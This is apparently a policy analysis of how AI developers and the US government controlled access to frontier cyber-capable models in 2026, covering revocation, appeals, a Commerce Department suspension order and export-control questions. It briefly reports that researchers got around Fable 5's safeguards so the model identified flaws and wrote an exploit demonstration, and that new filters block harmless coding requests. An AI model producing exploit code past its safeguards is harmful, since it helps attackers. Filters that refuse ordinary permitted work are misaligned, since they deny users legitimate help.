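Settings that users change to get access to a model can remain in place after that access is withdrawn. In June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on Bedrock, AWS revoked access to them for all users because of a US government order. Teams that had turned on data sharing to get the models had to restore their old privacy setting themselves, according to InfoQ.

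### Signals between organizations

The hospital company may know that a laptop has malware hours before the developer notices anything odd. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets one organization's system send another's a signed message about such events, and the recipient decides what to do. For example, a system can send a message when a session ends, a user's credential changes or a device no longer meets the company's security rules.

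Suppose the company's software finds malware on a tester's laptop at 2 p.m. and the tester's session with the model is due to last until 9 p.m. A shared signal could let the developer end the session within seconds, when an intruder might otherwise have access for seven hours. Since the software will also raise false alarms, asking the tester to sign in again from a clean device would often be better than closing the account.

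A developer that detects a stolen key also has to tell the partner, so that the partner can look for the leak. Otherwise, the thief may take the next key. Safety Cases could carry this warning, provided that someone reads them promptly.

### Telling the people affected

After the Salesloft thefts, some of Cloudflare's customers went 16 days without knowing that an intruder had the passwords they had pasted into support cases. A useful early notice would include which credential the intruder used, when the access began and ended, and what the intruder could reach with that credential. Other details can follow. Waiting for a complete investigation can take two months, as Okta's customers found in 2022.

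A complete notice is harder to write when the partner holds the records. The developer may know that an intruder used an account for six days, but only the partner can read what the model told the intruder. If the answers revealed a flaw in free software that thousands of companies use, the software's maintainers will hear about it only if the partner tells them. A partner embarrassed by the break-in or worried about its place in the program has a reason to say little. Developers could contractually require partners to search the records after any confirmed intrusion and warn the maintainers of affected software within a fixed time.

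### Grounds for losing access

Anthropic tells approved members of the Cyber Verification Program that it may review, narrow or withdraw a grant. It doesn't list the grounds there, but its published rules contain several. A member can lose access for breaking the usage policy or for serving customers through an unapproved service. Access can also stop without anyone intending harm, if there are too many users or if an API key belongs to a workspace that bans API keys.

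Anthropic also publishes reasons why an organization might not qualify:

- its main business is something other than defense
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does
- someone could divert the capabilities or legally compel the organization to give access
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, a group with which Anthropic takes a more cautious approach.

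These criteria are for admission, but they could presumably also count against an existing member whose circumstances change. For example, the outside testing firm might lose its grant without breaking a rule if a new owner shifted it toward intelligence work.

Anthropic may also respond to misuse by withdrawing temporary zero data retention without ending the customer's access. That seems a sensible intermediate penalty when the evidence is weak, because the customer can keep working while Anthropic gets a better view of the customer's activity. Under OpenAI's rules for Daybreak, individuals can lose their approval even without misuse if they turn off the required account security.

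### Appeals

Users can challenge a single blocked request fairly easily. In a June post reproduced on Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic pointed API customers to an appeal form and app users to the feedback buttons. It said the reports would help it tune its filters, which were blocking too many harmless requests.

Losing a whole grant is far more serious, but Anthropic's help page for the program describes no appeal against it. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, and a former member may be able to do the same. Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal if the company never learns what it did wrong. A hospital-software company with 70 idle testers would want to know the reason, have a named person to write to, and get an answer by a stated date from someone who did not make the original decision. Anthropic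 may have to withhold details that would teach attackers how it detects them, but it could usually say which rule it believes the company broke.

Under Private Safety Processing, customers can investigate an enforcement decision in their own records and choose to share relevant information with OpenAI to appeal. Sharing it may mean giving up some of the privacy they signed up for. For example, a law firm whose account OpenAI suspended over a supposed attack might be able to clear itself quickly by showing the conversation, but have no right to share it because it concerns a client. OpenAI would then have to judge the appeal from a category, a severity rating and the firm's explanation.

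## Government approval and nationality limits

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government made this decision, whereas Anthropic's rules for withdrawing access are written for cases in which the company itself decides. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and by midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

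### Nineteen days without Fable

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

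The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. In later tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

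On June 26, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, first on Anthropic's own platforms and then through the cloud companies. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

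Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes more sense if the concern was who could use the models rather than what the models could do. Anthropic knew which organizations used Mythos 5, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable.

### A rule about something Anthropic did not record

Under attribute-based control, a system cannot apply a rule correctly unless it has the facts that the rule refers to. Anthropic explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The order treated as foreign anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and most of what a developer knows about its users doesn't settle that:

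| What the developer has | What it shows |
|---|---|
| US passport | The holder is almost certainly allowed |
| Foreign passport | The holder is a citizen of another country, but may also be a US citizen or permanent resident |
| US driver's license | Who the holder is, but usually not their citizenship |
| Internet address | Roughly where the user is, which doesn't help when the rule also applies inside the United States |
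| API key | Nothing about the person |

Most users had never shown Anthropic any ID. The hospital-software company would know more about its 70 testers from its hiring records, but it would need time to sort them, and the order took effect immediately.

The company would also have to trace indirect use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through an internal tool, an autonomous agent or any other system that passes on prompts. If an American tester's agent uses the model and a Canadian colleague reads the results, it is hard to say who has used the model.

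The rule for the hospital company had five conditions. The order in effect added a sixth, *N*, that the person is a US citizen or permanent resident:

allow = G ∧ V ∧ W ∧ U ∧ F ∧ N

Since Anthropic didn't know *N* for nearly all its users, a system that refuses by default had to refuse nearly everyone.

Guessing which users were foreign would have been risky. If Fable had 100 million foreign users and Anthropic could identify 99.9% of them from billing addresses and other clues, the remaining 100,000 would be using the model in breach of a federal order. Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models on for a few organizations able to vouch for their staff, but it had no such arrangement ready that Friday evening.

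On June 26, the Commerce Department solved the problem by basing access on organization instead of nationality. Its letter dropped the license requirement for the organizations named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then had to check only whether an organization was on the list, which its access system could do. For a nationality rule to work, a government would have to give developers time to collect evidence of nationality, or make employers responsible for checking their own staff.

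### Can using a model be an export?

Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical information abroad. US rules also cover some sharing inside the country, because people can take knowledge home with them. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the release counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, a firm in Ohio that shows controlled engine designs to an engineer from India may need the same license it would need to mail them to India.

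Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The method is fast because it needs no public consultation. After Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on June 16, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter restricted people from every country, even though the rule it cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China.

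The Commerce Department's authority depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the model weights fit the law best. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

A model's answers might also qualify if they contained information necessary to develop something the law already controls, such as certain attack software. But the letter named the models, not any type of answer. Harvard Law Review also doubts that a company can have "released" an answer its model hasn't written yet.

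Treating mere use of a model as an export is harder to justify. The Commerce Department has traditionally not applied export controls to software that runs on the provider's servers. In January the House passed a bill to cover foreign remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that using a model can lead to copying it through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is good, but Commerce's argument also has some force, since Anthropic says three Chinese companies had already used thousands of accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

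On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, probably before a court could decide whether using a hosted model is an export, so the next such letter could raise the same question.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because inspectors can track a machine by its serial number. This is a strong objection to controls on weights that a developer has already published. For a hosted model, the developer's servers are a chokepoint. The government stopped all use of Fable within hours, but it could not block only the users it was worried about.

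### GPT-5.6 Sol and its first 20 customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request, starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

Bloomberg reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). This would mean that OpenAI was asking permission for each partner rather than only sharing a list of them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. OpenAI's wording doesn't contradict these reports, but it leaves out who had the final say.

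The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The model became generally available on July 9, after 13 days in preview. OpenAI wrote that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step toward wider release. Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the company did not see a government-curated access list as sustainable.

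A list of 20 customers avoids the problem Anthropic had with nationality, because a developer can easily check 20 names. But a customer's place on the list depends on the officials' criteria, which nobody published.

### The June executive order

Both episodes came just after President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

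A classified test measures how capable AI models are at cyberattacks and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

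The order's text places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the point just before public release that many accounts describe. The government's time with the model therefore reduces the defenders' head start. If rivals need 6 to 12 months to catch up, as Anthropic forecast in June, a full 30 days would take up about 8% to 16% of that time.

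The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licenses or permits for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) concluded that the order relies on incentives to take part and does not require approval before public release. Ten days later, Commerce used a separate legal power to restrict a model that was already public.

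### Who chooses the trusted partners?

On July 17, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relying on two unnamed people, that the White House was taking over decisions Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. One said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, would give the White House control over which companies could use new models. According to one source, future previews would need explicit government approval of each partner.

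A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official called all testing and meetings voluntary and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial and the report can both be accurate up to a point, because the official was talking about the timing and scope of releases, while CNBC's sources were talking about who gets early access. The executive order provides for choosing partners jointly. Even a nonbinding request can be effective, since a developer that had just watched Commerce take a competitor's product off the market would think hard before refusing. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access.

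The administration met its August 1 deadline for the framework but did not publish it. On August 4, it reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt some cheaper models with published weights.

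In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership in the trusted partner program might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but found that people outside the administration didn't understand how the program worked. The hospital-software company could prepare for Anthropic's checks by arranging an audit and collecting test reports, but it would have no comparable way to prepare for the government's.

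### The position in December 2026

The nationality rule ended on June 30. Anthropic now admits users to its restricted models through its own verification program, though US officials still take part in reviews for Specialized Access. Outsiders cannot tell whether those officials can veto an applicant, or whether they treat a foreign electric utility differently from an American one.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner noted that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question already mattered in practice, because the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.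 The White House doesn't appear to have published the framework since.

Formally, a US developer needs nobody's permission to release a model or choose its partners, but the largest developers seem to consult the government first, under terms that are not public.

### Secret intelligence and public accountability

The best reason to involve the government is that it knows things developers don't. Suppose a new testing firm applies to Anthropic with genuine registration papers, two certified testers and a convincing client reference. An intelligence agency may know that the firm's owner works for a foreign spy service. The agency can't publish this, and Anthropic would be unlikely to discover it from the documents.

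This argument supports giving the government a right to object to particular applicants. It is a much weaker argument for having officials choose the whole list, since they will have no secret information about most hospitals or software companies. A secret objection can be mistaken, so someone with a security clearance who took no part in the original decision should be able to review it.

Supporters of state involvement can also argue that it would make access decisions more accountable. Reddie observes that private firms are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology, although their commercial incentives may not match the public interest. Voters can remove a government, but they have no say over the Anthropic staff who decide who gets access. State involvement would partly answer the objection that developers have become kingmakers.

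Government approval works only if officials follow rules that someone can enforce. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described the GPT-5.6 list as "No law. No process. No oversight." The executive order creates no rights that a rejected company could enforce against the government. If an agency leaves a hospital off the list, the hospital may have no one to appeal to, and so may be worse off than under a developer's published criteria.

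Anthropic's position is closer to the government's than their dispute in June might suggest. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with safeguards against political favoritism. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. These promises may improve testing, but a small developer would struggle to match them if good relations with the government came to depend on them.

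Speed is another argument for letting officials act alone. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the reasoning that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, it is safer to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Anthropic replied that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same rule applied to everyone, because no developer can prevent every bypass. Both points seem right. An emergency power is reasonable when officials don't yet know how bad a problem is, but unless they produce evidence, it should expire within days, sooner than the 19 days Fable was unavailable.

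### Secrecy, favoritism and allies

More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy helps the largest developers, who have seen the rules, while smaller and open-source companies were largely left out of the briefings. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

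The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills worry the agency. This reasoning doesn't apply to the criteria for trusted partners or the deadlines for a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of this information for their own programs.

Favoritism is harder to prove. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the earlier decision had been right, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that they were singling out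 Anthropic. They still treated the companies differently, since OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got an order after its own. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the facts justified the difference.

In July, Axios reported that the administration was also blocking allied countries from the most powerful models and criticizing Europe for not having a stronger AI industry. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to bring back Glasswing's international partners, even though the export controls had ended.

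Officials could argue that each foreign partner adds a place where a model might leak, and that US agencies can investigate a company in Ohio more easily than one in Portugal. Those concerns may justify extra checks. But *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that countries cut off from American models have a strong reason to build their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers. The alternatives were improving quickly. On July 17, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable, said the United States could lose the AI race this way because "the rest of the world won't play by our rules".

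Excluding allies can also make Americans less safe, because the same programs run in many countries. If hospitals in Lyon and Ohio use the same medicine-ordering program, and the Lyon hospital's security team could have used the model to find a serious flaw in it, denying that team access leaves both hospitals exposed.
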